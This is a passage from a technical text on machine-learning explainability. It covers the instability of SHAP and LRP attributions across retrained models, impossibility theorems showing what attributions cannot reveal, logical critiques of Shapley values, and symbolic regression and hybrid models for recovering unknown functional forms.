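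Choosing the more intuitive explanation is risky because it filters out the surprising behaviour an explanation is supposed to reveal. Of the fourteen participants who said they met conflicting explanations in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used a measure of how well the explanation fits the model.

### Equally accurate networks that use different features

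Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are almost equal throughout the data. The functions 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then make nearly the same predictions, so their training errors are nearly equal. A network's random starting weights and the order of its training examples can affect which function it approximates. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the interventional attributions for the three functions are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1).

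Conditional Shapley values reduce the difference but don't remove it. If the features are normally distributed with means of 0, equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, the attributions are (1.1, 0.9) for 2x₁ and (0.9, 1.1) for 2x₂. The order of the two features still reverses.

LRP is also sensitive to retraining, though how much depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of a language model on each dataset with different seeds and kept those that were equally accurate. They measured stability by correlating each copy's relevances for a text with the average relevances of the other copies. Stability was almost perfect in one task, where sentences in the first class contained the name "John" and those in the second contained "James".

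The researchers then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. Stability for that class fell to about 0.7. LRP can only assign relevance to words that are present, and no word in these sentences indicated the class.

They also found a significant difference between two realistic tasks: telling astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts, and telling French news reports from opinion pieces. They suspect that the scientific abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, but the texts also differed in length and language.

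Changing the type of model can also change the attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP values of models that made the same predictions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. Models of the same type tended to agree, while tree-based and linear models agreed much less, partly because a linear model can't represent interactions. However, the models only had to predict the same class. Two models can both refuse a loan with quite different scores, and their attributions should then differ.

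### Why no ranking can have all three properties

Caraker and colleagues proved that correlated features can make it impossible for a ranking to have three desirable properties at once:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, without ties. This is unrelated to the completeness property that makes attributions add up.

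Suppose that model f gives feature j a larger attribution than feature k, and that an equally good model f′ does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j above k for f′. But a ranking that is faithful to f′ has to put k above j, so a complete ranking cannot be both stable and faithful to both models.

The proof is short because most of the result follows from the assumption that both models exist. Caraker and colleagues justify that assumption by symmetry. If swapping the two features doesn't change the data distribution, and the training procedure treats both features the same way, the two orders are equally likely.

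Correlation between two features isn't enough to make their importance ranking unstable, although the paper's subtitle suggests that it is. In a set of LendingClub loan records, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but none of the rankings was unstable, because the features in each pair clearly differed in importance. In the tumour data, perimeter and area had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order reversed 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50% that coin flips would give.

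To see how common such cases are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had its order reversed in more than 10% of the models. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

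One unstable pair was enough for a dataset to count toward these percentages, and larger datasets have more pairs, so the percentages don't mean that most rankings are mostly wrong. The researchers call 68% a lower bound because a test with 20 models often misses a pair just above the threshold. But the figure could also be too high. The researchers calculate that a pair that reverses in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable, and a dataset may contain hundreds of pairs. The datasets also came mainly from a benchmark collection, so they may not be typical of data used in practice.

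### Averaging over retrained models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training about 25 models with different seeds and averaging their attributions. On simulated data, this reduced the reversal rate for correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%.

The number of models needed depends on how close the two features are. Let Δ be the average gap between their attributions and σ the standard deviation of that gap across models. To keep reversals below 5%, the analyst needs about

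M = 2.71 · (σ/Δ)²

models, and can estimate σ and Δ from a pilot run of five. If σ is twice Δ, 11 models are enough. For perimeter and area in the tumour data, the formula gives about 120, and their order still reversed 30% of the time after averaging over 25.

If two features are interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models will settle their order, so a stable ranking has to report them as tied. In practice, the two averages will never be exactly equal, so Caraker and colleagues divide the average gap by its standard error and report a tie if the result is below 1.96. With only five models, this threshold is too low, and the usual t-test would require 2.78.

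Another option is to add up the attributions of correlated features before ranking them. In the earlier example, the total for x₁ and x₂ is 2 for all three functions.

### Explaining the model that made the decision

Someone affected by a decision may not need an attribution that is stable across models. Suppose a bank's network computes 2x₁. Changing x₂ can't affect the applicant's score, but averaging attributions over retrained networks might give (1, 1), which suggests that it can. Caraker and colleagues accept that a single deployed model has a reproducible ranking. They distinguish between explaining what one model learned and explaining what a training procedure tends to learn, and averaging serves only the second purpose. Other theorems still limit what attributions can reveal about a single fixed model.

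The bank still has reason to care about stability if it retrains its network regularly. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated income features, the main reason given to 43% of refused applicants depended on which of 25 models produced it. Each reason may be correct for its own model, so the bank should explain a refusal using the version of the network that made the decision. A biologist choosing genes for the next experiment needs a ranking that holds when the network is retrained with a different random seed.

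### What to report with an attribution

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The table condenses the checklist's central items, adds a retraining check, and applies them all to the refused loan. The retraining results are invented.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explained score | The model, the output and what counts as a feature | The score of −2, before the lending threshold; three monthly amounts |
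| Method and rule | The value function or the LRP rule for each layer, and any rescaling or removal of signs | Single-baseline Shapley values with signs |
| Baseline | The reference input or group | An average applicant with a score of 3 |
| Estimator error | The number of samples and the variation between runs | None; the calculation covered all 8 feature sets |
| Stability | What changed under other methods, baselines and seeds | Debt came first in all 20 retrained networks; income and living costs swapped places in 6 |

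The full checklist also includes the axioms the method satisfies, the result of a randomisation test, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the ways the method tends to fail in that setting.

Even an exact algorithm can produce values with some estimator error. One of Sarpong and Commey's sample reports describes TreeSHAP values as having "no sampling error", although the baseline consists of 1,000 reference cases. If these are a random sample, a different 1,000 would give slightly different values, and the analyst can measure the difference by drawing a new sample.

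The checklist's stability measures mostly concern small changes to the input. Sarpong and Commey treat uncertainty from training as an open problem, so an analyst has to add the retraining results separately. For correlated features, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the group's total attribution and how often the order within the group reversed.

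## Inferences that attributions do not license, and direct tests that replace them

In the loan example, income has an attribution of +3, but a pay rise would not change the score. We can see this because we know the function, but someone who has only a network and its attributions might conclude that more income would help, or that a feature with an attribution of zero makes no difference. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) found that attributions can fail to support such conclusions even when calculated exactly. Unlike instability across retrained networks, this problem affects a single fixed network.

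### A rising function with a negative attribution

The function f = x² − x outputs 0 at x = 1. Its average output is 0.6 over a baseline of cases in which x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6. Since x is the only feature, a complete method must attribute the whole difference, −0.6, to x. But the slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = +1, so raising x slightly raises the output.

Suppose the baseline consists of two equally common values, −0.775 and 0.775. Moving from 0.775 to 1 raises the output by about 0.17, while moving from −0.775 to 1 lowers it by about 1.37. The attribution is the average of these changes, −0.6. It is negative because the drop from the distant value is larger than the rise from the nearby one, although that drop has no bearing on what happens near 1.

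This function belongs to the family ax² − x. With the same baseline, the attribution at x = 1 is positive only if a is above 2.5, but the slope there is positive whenever a is above 0.5. If we draw a from a standard normal distribution, the signs disagree for about 30% of the functions. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that they disagree at least a quarter of the time for any power of x from 2 upwards whose average in the baseline is between 0.5 and 1.

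### Why one attribution fits opposite behaviours

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. The user must decide from the attributions alone whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near the input. Specificity is the user's lowest probability of correctly answering "rising" across all the rising functions the model could be, and sensitivity is the equivalent for falling functions. A user who always answers "rising" has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and one who flips a coin has 0.5 for both. Specificity and sensitivity add up to 1 in both cases, so attributions help only if they raise the sum above 1.

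The theorem shows that they can't, for any method that is complete and linear, if the class of possible models is rich enough. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Interventional Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

A class is rich enough if it contains functions that behave in the specified way near the input and consist of a few linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. Some of the baseline must also lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.

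The table shows three functions of one feature, each of which a small ReLU network can represent exactly. The input is 2 and the baseline is 0.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution of a complete method | Output at 2.5 | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.75 | 3 |
| min(3x, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| min(4x, 5 − x) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | −2 |

All three functions have an attribution of 3, but raising x from 2 to 2.5 raises the output of one, leaves another unchanged and lowers the third.

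The proof generalises this construction. When a model is a sum of single-feature functions, completeness and linearity imply that each feature's attribution must equal its function's value at the input minus that function's average over the baseline. We can therefore choose any behaviour near the input, then adjust the function's values farther away until the average produces the attribution we want. In this way, we can build one function that rises near the input and another that falls there, both with the same attribution. A user who sees only that attribution has to treat both functions alike, so the chance of being right about one equals the chance of being wrong about the other, and the chances of being right about each can't add up to more than 1.

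### How far the theorem reaches

The attributions in the table remain valid despite the theorem. Each function outputs 3 more at 2 than at 0, and the attributions correctly divide up that difference. But it is a mistake to use them to predict what a change near the input would do.

The theorem also describes the worst case. Every method of inferring behaviour from attributions fails on some function in the class, but training may seldom produce such functions. The inference can be safe if we know that the model is simple. In a linear model, for instance, dividing a feature's attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline average gives the slope. Knowing a limit on how fast the output can change isn't enough, because functions within that limit can still have the same attribution but opposite behaviours.

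An analyst can also plot Shapley values for many inputs. The functions in the table have no interactions, so the plot would trace the functions' curves, as Bordt and von Luxburg proved for additive models. But each extra point requires running the model again, and those runs already show how the output changes.

The theorem doesn't cover basic LRP, which has no baseline and so isn't complete in this sense. In a ReLU network, basic LRP equals gradient times input, so dividing a feature's relevance by its value gives the slope. In the table, LRP's signs match how the output changes when x rises. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient is always enough to distinguish a sensitive output from an insensitive one if the change is small enough. How small depends on the function, and we can't work it out from the gradient. For example, the slope of min(3x, 3) is 3 at x = 0.9, but the output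 stops rising at x = 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 *Nature* paper in which Liu, Rizzo and colleagues used Shapley values to study which patients cancer trials could admit. Liu and colleagues concluded that eligibility criteria with values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how the treatment affects survival. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it needs features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either uses a criterion or drops it. But a Shapley value can also be zero because a criterion helps in some combinations of criteria and hurts in others. Dropping the criterion from the actual set and recalculating the hazard ratio would test its effect directly.

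### How trained networks did

Training might favour functions for which attributions are more reliable, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks with different seeds on each of three standard image datasets and five tabular datasets, which covered wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, *E. coli* proteins and abalone age.

For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, up or down, and recorded the output. This gave them the correct answers for two tasks. The recourse task asks whether raising the feature gives a higher average output than lowering it. The spurious-feature task asks whether the output varies more than it does in 80% of comparable cases. They then tried to recover these answers from the attributions with 40 thresholds, using the signed value for recourse and the absolute value for spurious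 features.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but they also often failed. For integrated gradients, a baseline with every feature at its minimum generally worked better than one with every feature at its average, though both were often close to random. Changing the features by anywhere from 1% to 50% of their range gave similar results.

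On images, every method performed close to chance. This is weaker evidence against the methods than the tabular results are, because the features were single pixels, which usually have little effect on a classifier. The SHAP values for images also came from a program that hides groups of pixels, so they are only rough estimates for any one pixel. On some tabular datasets, the gradient succeeded at the same task on the same networks where SHAP failed, so SHAP missed information that could be obtained from the network.

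### Advice near a turning point

Switching to a different attribution method may not give reliable advice on what to change. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, show that two reasonable demands on an attribution method conflict. One is that the attribution always points towards a change that gets the desired result. The other is that it varies continuously with the input, so that nearly identical people get nearly identical explanations.

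Suppose a model accepts anyone whose single feature x is at least 1 or at most −1, and that people can change x by at most 1. Someone at 0.2 can be accepted only by raising x, and someone at −0.2 only by lowering it. If the sign of the attribution is to tell people which way to change x, it must be positive at 0.2 and negative at −0.2. If the attribution also varies continuously with x, it must be zero somewhere between them. A person at that point gets no direction, even though at least one direction would work.

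This conflict arises only near points where the right advice changes, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to any input. The conflict also affects methods that are neither complete nor linear. A search for the smallest successful change avoids it because the search's output need not be continuous. At 0, the search can return both options, but at 0.2 it can return only one.

### Running the model near the input

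Both tasks in the experiments concern the model's outputs near a given input, so an analyst can run the model on nearby inputs. To test whether the output depends on a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying n random values of the feature between its current value and a value δ higher. If the output changes for any of them, the model depends on the feature.

How many values we need depends on how fast the output can change. Suppose it never changes by more than L per unit of the feature, and that somewhere in the interval it differs from its original value by at least ε. It must then also differ at every point within ε/L of that place. This stretch has a width of 2ε/L, so a random value falls in it with probability 2ε/(Lδ). The chance that at least one of n values does so is

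1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the stretch covers 0.02 of an interval 0.05 long. Each evaluation then has a 40% chance of detecting the dependence, and the chance that at least one of five detects it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

The formula assumes that the whole stretch lies inside the interval. If the output changes by ε only at the far end, half the stretch lies outside the interval. The chance of detecting the dependence with five evaluations then falls to about 0.67, and an analyst would need 11 to exceed 0.9. Evenly spaced values do better than random ones. With the same numbers, testing increases of 0.015, 0.030 and 0.045 always detects the dependence, because every point where the output could have changed by ε is within 0.0075 of one of them.

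A positive result is conclusive, because the output can change only if it depends on what we changed. If no change appears, the conclusion depends on the assumed Lipschitz constant L, whose true value analysts rarely know for a deep network. If the true L is 10 instead of 1, a change of the same size can fit in a spike a tenth as wide, which five random evaluations find only 18% of the time.

The cost grows very quickly when several features may have to change together. With p features, the chance per evaluation is 0.4 to the power p:

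| Features that may change together | Chance of detection per evaluation | Evaluations for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5 |
| 2 | 16% | 14 |
| 5 | 1% | 224 |
| 10 | 0.01% | about 22,000 |
| 20 | 0.000001% | about 210 million |

These figures again assume that the region where the output changes lies entirely within the range tested. If the region were instead at the least favourable corner of that range, ten features would require about 22 million evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no other way of choosing the inputs can prevent the number of evaluations from growing exponentially with the number of features in the worst case. This is because the output might change only inside one small cube among very many, with nothing outside it to guide the search.

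Most analysts don't need to rule out every combination of small changes. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the copyright tag from a horse picture, they changed hundreds of pixels at once, but they needed only one extra run because they had a specific edit in mind. With many features, we need many runs only when we don't know which joint change might matter, and an attribution can help us choose one to test.

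### When an explanation narrows down the function

Bilodeau and colleagues start from a particular task, whereas Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether we can learn anything at all from an explanation about how the model behaves on other inputs. They begin with the functions the model could be, given what we know in advance, and keep those that give the right output for the explained input. Then they keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step makes the set less flexible.

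Rademacher complexity measures the flexibility of a set of functions by how well they can fit random labels at n random points. Requiring an explanation to reduce this flexibility excludes explanations that are faithful but useless. For example, "the score is −2 because the model's output is −2" is true of the model, but it rules out no functions beyond those the score already rules out.

Whether an explanation is informative depends on what we already know about the model:

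| Explanation | What we know about the model | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | It is differentiable | No |
| Gradient | Its slopes are limited and change slowly | Yes |
| SHAP | It is a decision tree of any depth | No |
| SHAP | It is a decision tree of limited depth | Yes |
| Some input from another class | It is a decision tree of any depth | No |
| The nearest input from another class | It is a decision tree of any depth | Yes |
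| A rule with exceptions | It is a decision tree of any depth | No |
| A rule without exceptions | It is a decision tree of any depth | Yes |

A differentiable function can turn sharply just beyond the input, so its gradient at the input may not predict how the function changes farther away. Even a function that stays very close to a straight line can have tiny, steep wiggles, and the gradient can then be the slope of a wiggle instead of the slope of the line.

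The reason SHAP fails is less obvious, because SHAP uses outputs from all over the data. Apart from the average output, an input's SHAP values depend only on points that share at least one exact feature value with it. If the features are continuous, a random new case almost never shares one. A deep tree can therefore assign outputs to those points separately from all others. The same holds for sums of deep single-feature trees, even though SHAP correctly gives each feature's own contribution in such models.

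The informative explanations in the last rows of the table describe a whole region of inputs. If we know the nearest input from another class, then every closer input must have the same class as the original. Most software only looks for some nearby input from another class and can't guarantee that none is closer.

A gradient can also support predictions about nearby inputs if it comes with a guarantee of local stability, which limits how fast the gradient changes within a certain radius. Suppose a function of one feature has a slope of 1 at the input, and that within a radius of 0.2 the slope changes by at most 0.5 per unit. Raising the feature by 0.2 then raises the output by between 0.19 and 0.21. The slope alone would not give these bounds. Establishing the guarantee requires proving that the limit holds for the network everywhere within the radius.

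"Informative" has a narrow meaning in these results. Because SHAP values are complete, they reveal the average output exactly. For deep trees this counts as no information, because a tree can fit any finite set of random labels and still have the required average. An analyst who wanted to know the average has still learned something. Conversely, an explanation may count as informative even if it excludes only a few functions. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet measure how much an explanation reveals.

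Günther and colleagues also consider the objection that a local explanation should explain one decision and need not reveal anything about the rest of the function. They answer that all the usual algorithms evaluate the function at other inputs, so those inputs affect the explanation. This is true, but it doesn't show that a user who only wants to divide a difference in output among the features needs to predict other outputs. The objection is weaker for an auditor, who has to know how a system treats other people. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanations are suitable for audits without additional guarantees.

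*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers accompany an explanation with information about its robustness and validity and instructions for interpreting it. The provider would then have to state which conclusions the explanation supports, instead of leaving users to work this out. For the refused loan, a card could state that the +3 for income compares the applicant with an average one and doesn't predict the effect of a pay rise.

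### Features that could not change the decision

A separate criticism of Shapley values uses logic instead of averages. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) look for minimal sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and minimal if removing any feature would lose that guarantee. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

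The refused loan shows the appeal of this definition. No change in income or living costs would get this applicant the loan, so debt alone is sufficient for the refusal and is the only relevant feature. But the Shapley values also give weight to income and living costs.

Shapley values and logical relevance can even reverse each other. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* gives a model of two features that can each be 0 or 1, with all four inputs equally likely:

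| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. The average output is 0.75, so the two Shapley values must sum to 0.25. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. Learning x₂ first raises it to 1.25, and learning x₁ then lowers it to 1. The effects of x₁ in the two orders, +0.25 and −0.25, average to a Shapley value of 0, and x₂ gets the entire 0.25.

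*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that irrelevant features can get nonzero Shapley values and relevant features can get zero, and that both can happen in the same case. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extended the counterexamples to features with more than two values and models with more than two classes.

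In some of the counterexamples with several classes, the Shapley values are calculated by averaging the class numbers, so renumbering the classes could change them. Analysts usually avoid this problem by explaining a logit or a probability. The two-feature example doesn't have it, because its outputs are ordinary numbers rather than class labels.

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that a feature should have no importance if its value can neither secure nor change the prediction, though they accept that the two measures could be seen as answering different questions. They add that a smallest set of features whose change alters the prediction never contains an irrelevant feature. In the example, changing x₁ alone raises the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing x₂ alone leaves it at 1.

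Their argument refutes the common reading that a feature with a Shapley value of zero makes no difference to the decision and one with a high value does. It doesn't refute the use of Shapley values to divide a difference among features. The 0.25 for x₂ correctly reflects that, over all four inputs, the output is higher on average when x₂ is 1. That fact helps account for this output's difference from the average, but it doesn't show what could change the output.

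The critics have since moved closer to this view. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) blame the value function rather than Shapley's formula, and propose new scores based on logical explanations. For instance, we could give a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, x₁ would get 1 and x₂ would get 0. The usual value function can also give a sensible result here if the baseline suits the question. With (0, 1) as the single baseline, x₁ gets −0.5 and x₂ gets 0.

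Logical relevance is a yes-or-no property, so by itself it can't rank the relevant features. For the neighbour whose loan the bank approved, income, living costs and debt are all relevant, since a bad enough value of any one would lead to a refusal. The definition also covers every combination of values, including ones that never occur in the data. Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that determining relevance can take a lot of computation.

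Even in a small model, people can disagree about whether a feature matters, because the answer can depend on which other features they treat as fixed. *Regional Explanations* argues that Shapley values and LIME can credit features that have no local importance, even when the calculations are exact and the features are independent. Suppose a model returns x₁ if a switch x₃ is on and x₂ if it is off, and that each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1, 1), changing x₂ has no effect while the switch stays on. The Shapley values are 3/8 for x₁, 1/8 for x₂ and 0 for the switch. The logical definition of relevance counts all three features, including x₂, because x₁ and x₂ together guarantee an output of 1 whether the switch is on or off.

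## Finding an unknown functional form with targeted questions

Running a model near one input shows whether the output depends on a feature. To find the equation that links several features to the output, we need to run the model at inputs where the candidate equations disagree. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the unknown relation and the range of inputs over which it matters.
2. List the forms it might have.
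3. Find inputs at which these forms predict clearly different outputs.
4. Run the model at those inputs and drop the forms that fail.
5. Test the surviving form on inputs that played no part in choosing it.

### Telling four functions apart

The product, the minimum, the threshold function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the average all have Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero. Their outputs at other inputs are different:

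| Function | Output at (0.5, 0.5) | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0.8, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ · x₂ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.32 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If the output at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.25, only the product fits, and if it is 0, only the threshold function fits. If it is 0.5, the minimum and the average both fit, and a second run at (1, 0) can distinguish them.

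A single run at (0.8, 0.4) could also distinguish the four functions, since each gives a different output there. But the product and the minimum differ by only 0.08, and a trained network only approximates the function it has learned. If its outputs can be off by 0.05, an output of 0.36 would fit both. Two runs with larger gaps between the functions' outputs are safer.

The fifth step protects against an incomplete list. Suppose the network's outputs at the first two points are 0.25 and 0. The product fits, but so does the square of the minimum, which is not on the list. At (0.8, 0.4) the squared minimum is 0.16 and the product is 0.32, so running the network there would reveal the mistake. If we want a law of nature and not just a description of the network, this last test needs new measurements.

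### Testing for structure before looking for a formula

With many variables, nobody can list all the plausible formulas. Symbolic regression programs, which search for a formula that fits a table of numbers, have the same problem because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) made the search manageable by first asking simpler questions about the function's structure. The table rarely contains the exact points needed to answer them, so the program trains a neural network on the table and queries the network instead.

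One question is whether two variables matter only through their difference. The program adds the same amount a to both and checks whether the output stays the same:

f(x₁ + a, x₂ + a, x₃, …) = f(x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

If the two sides agree to within seven times the network's error on held-out data, the program replaces the two variables with their difference and starts again with one fewer variable. Similar tests check whether two variables affect the output only through their sum, product or ratio. In the loan example, raising income and living costs by the same amount never changes the score, so the model uses only the difference between them, which is a large part of the formula.

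Another question is whether the function splits into two parts that have no variables in common. The program fixes reference values c₁ and c₂, usually the averages in the data, and checks one of two equations:

- Additive separability: f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) + f(c₁, x₂) − f(c₁, c₂)
- Multiplicative separability: f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) · f(c₁, x₂) / f(c₁, c₂)

The second equation holds for any product g(x₁)h(x₂) because the extra factors g(c₁) and h(c₂) cancel. Similarly, the first holds for any sum because the extra terms cancel. The table shows the results of both tests for the four functions at (0.4, 0.4), with reference values of 1.

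| Function | Actual output | Additive prediction | Multiplicative prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ · x₂ | 0.16 | −0.2 | 0.16 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.16 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | −0.2 | 0.16 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.49 |

Only the average passes the additive test and only the product passes the multiplicative one. To separate the remaining two, we can test whether the output depends only on the sum of the inputs by changing them from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.6). The threshold function's output stays at 0.2, while the minimum rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

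Testing at a single point can give the wrong answer, though. At (0.6, 0.6) the threshold function passes the additive test, because its output of 0.2 equals 0.6 + 0.6 − 1. The program therefore averages the squared discrepancy over the whole dataset. It accepts a split if the typical discrepancy, relative to the typical size of the output, is less than ten times the network's error.

Udrescu and Tegmark show how these tests combine on Newton's law of gravitation, which has nine variables when written with coordinates:

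F = Gm₁m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²]

The program starts with dimensional analysis, which relies on both sides of an equation having the same units. This leaves six variables without units. The symmetry test finds two pairs that matter only through their differences, which leaves four variables. The separability test then splits off the ratio of the masses, and the program solves both remaining parts by fitting polynomials, one of them after inverting it.

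*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) extended the tests to more general structures by using gradients. Suppose x₁ and x₂ affect the output only through some unknown combination. Changing x₃ can then change the slopes for x₁ and x₂, but not their ratio. For (x₁ + 2x₂) · x₃, for example, the slopes are x₃ and 2x₃, so the second is always twice the first. The program can therefore detect that a combination exists without first identifying it. A gradient at one input reveals little about a function's form, but comparing gradients at several inputs can answer questions such as whether two variables act only through a combination.

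Some of the newer tests also need second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so Udrescu and colleagues use networks with smooth nonlinear functions. The separability equations above need only the network's outputs, so they can still help explain an existing ReLU network.

### Symbolic regression and its success rates

Once the tests have broken a problem into small pieces, AI Feynman tries to fit each piece with a polynomial of degree four or less. If that fails, it tries every possible expression, starting with the shortest, until one fits or time runs out.

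AI Feynman found all 100 equations that Udrescu and Tegmark had taken from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, using up to two hours of computing per equation. Eureqa, the best commercial program at the time, found 71. Udrescu and Tegmark had tuned AI Feynman on these equations, so its results on 20 harder ones that they had set aside are more informative. It found 90% of those, while Eureqa found 15%.

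AI Feynman did less well on a collection of mostly arbitrary formulas, solving 66.7% of them compared with 48.9% for Eureqa. Its structural tests help only if a function has structure, and these formulas lacked the symmetries common in physics. The tests can also miss existing structure. In the formula for the power of gravitational waves, a fifth power in the denominator made the outputs vary so widely that the network was too inaccurate for the separability test to succeed. Without splitting the formula into simpler parts, trying every expression would have taken about two years.

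AI Feynman's success rate is much lower on other benchmarks. Without noise, it solves 55.8% of the Feynman problems in SRBench, a standard benchmark. That was the best published result until *Vitrify Exact Learning* (Irwin, Mathiasen and Etminan, 2026) reported 74.1% for a method that the authors' company offers. That method is designed for very precise values, and its success rate falls below 1% at every level of added noise in the benchmark. AI Feynman solves 33% at the lowest of these levels and 0.7% at the highest.

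*Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports a criticism that the Feynman problems poorly reflect real physics because they draw variables uniformly from a fixed range. A revised version, SRSD, divides the problems by difficulty. According to figures cited in *MOSAIC-SR* (2026), AI Feynman solves about 30% of the easy problems and at most 6% of the medium and hard ones.

Newer programs also use language models to guide the search. *InsightSR* (2026) reports recovering 95% of the Feynman equations exactly this way. A language model has probably seen these equations in training, so unfamiliar versions are a better test. On transformed equations from another benchmark, InsightSR scored 80%, compared with a previous best of 50%. But this score measures the accuracy of the formulas' outputs, and a wrong formula can have accurate outputs.

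PySR, a widely used program that evolves formulas by mutation and selection, exactly recovered about 30% of the equations in *ERBench* (2026), while the other methods recovered hardly any. It was almost perfect on equations with one to three operations and got worse as the equations became longer or the data noisier.

These results suggest asking for one small part of a relation at a time. They also matter to anyone who applies symbolic regression to a trained network to find a law behind its training data. Udrescu and Tegmark note that the network's approximation errors act like noise in the later steps, even if the original data were nearly exact.

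### Networks that replace only the unknown term

Scientists often know most of an equation already. For an object falling through air, for example,

m dv/dt = mg − D(v)

where m is its mass, v its speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and D(v) the drag. If only the drag is unknown, we can put a small network in place of D(v) and keep the rest of the equation. Training adjusts the network until the simulated speeds match the measured ones. The result is a hybrid model, in which the network has one input and one output and both have a physical meaning.

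Now we can ask how drag grows with speed. Suppose the trained network gives a drag of 0.8 newtons at 2 metres per second and 3.2 newtons at 4. If drag follows a power law, the exponent is the slope on a plot with logarithmic axes:

log(3.2 / 0.8) / log(4 / 2) = 2

This suggests D = 0.2v², which predicts a drag of 1.8 newtons at 3 metres per second. We can check that prediction by running the network again, and then by making a new measurement.

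An attribution at one speed can't replace this calculation. With a baseline of zero speed, any complete method attributes the whole 3.2 newtons at 4 metres per second to v. It would do the same if the drag were 0.8v or 0.05v³. Gradient times input is 6.4, twice the drag, which suggests an exponent of 2 near that speed. But checking whether drag follows the same power law at other speeds requires running the network at those speeds.

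Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, give a general framework for hybrid models. One of their examples is a classic pair of equations for a population of prey, x, and a population of predators, y:

dx/dt = αx − βxy, dy/dt = γxy − δy

In a hypothetical example, a scientist knows the birth rate of the prey and assumes that predators die at a constant rate per head, but doesn't know how the two populations interact. Networks replace the two interaction terms. After training, symbolic regression on the networks recovered both terms, including their xy form.

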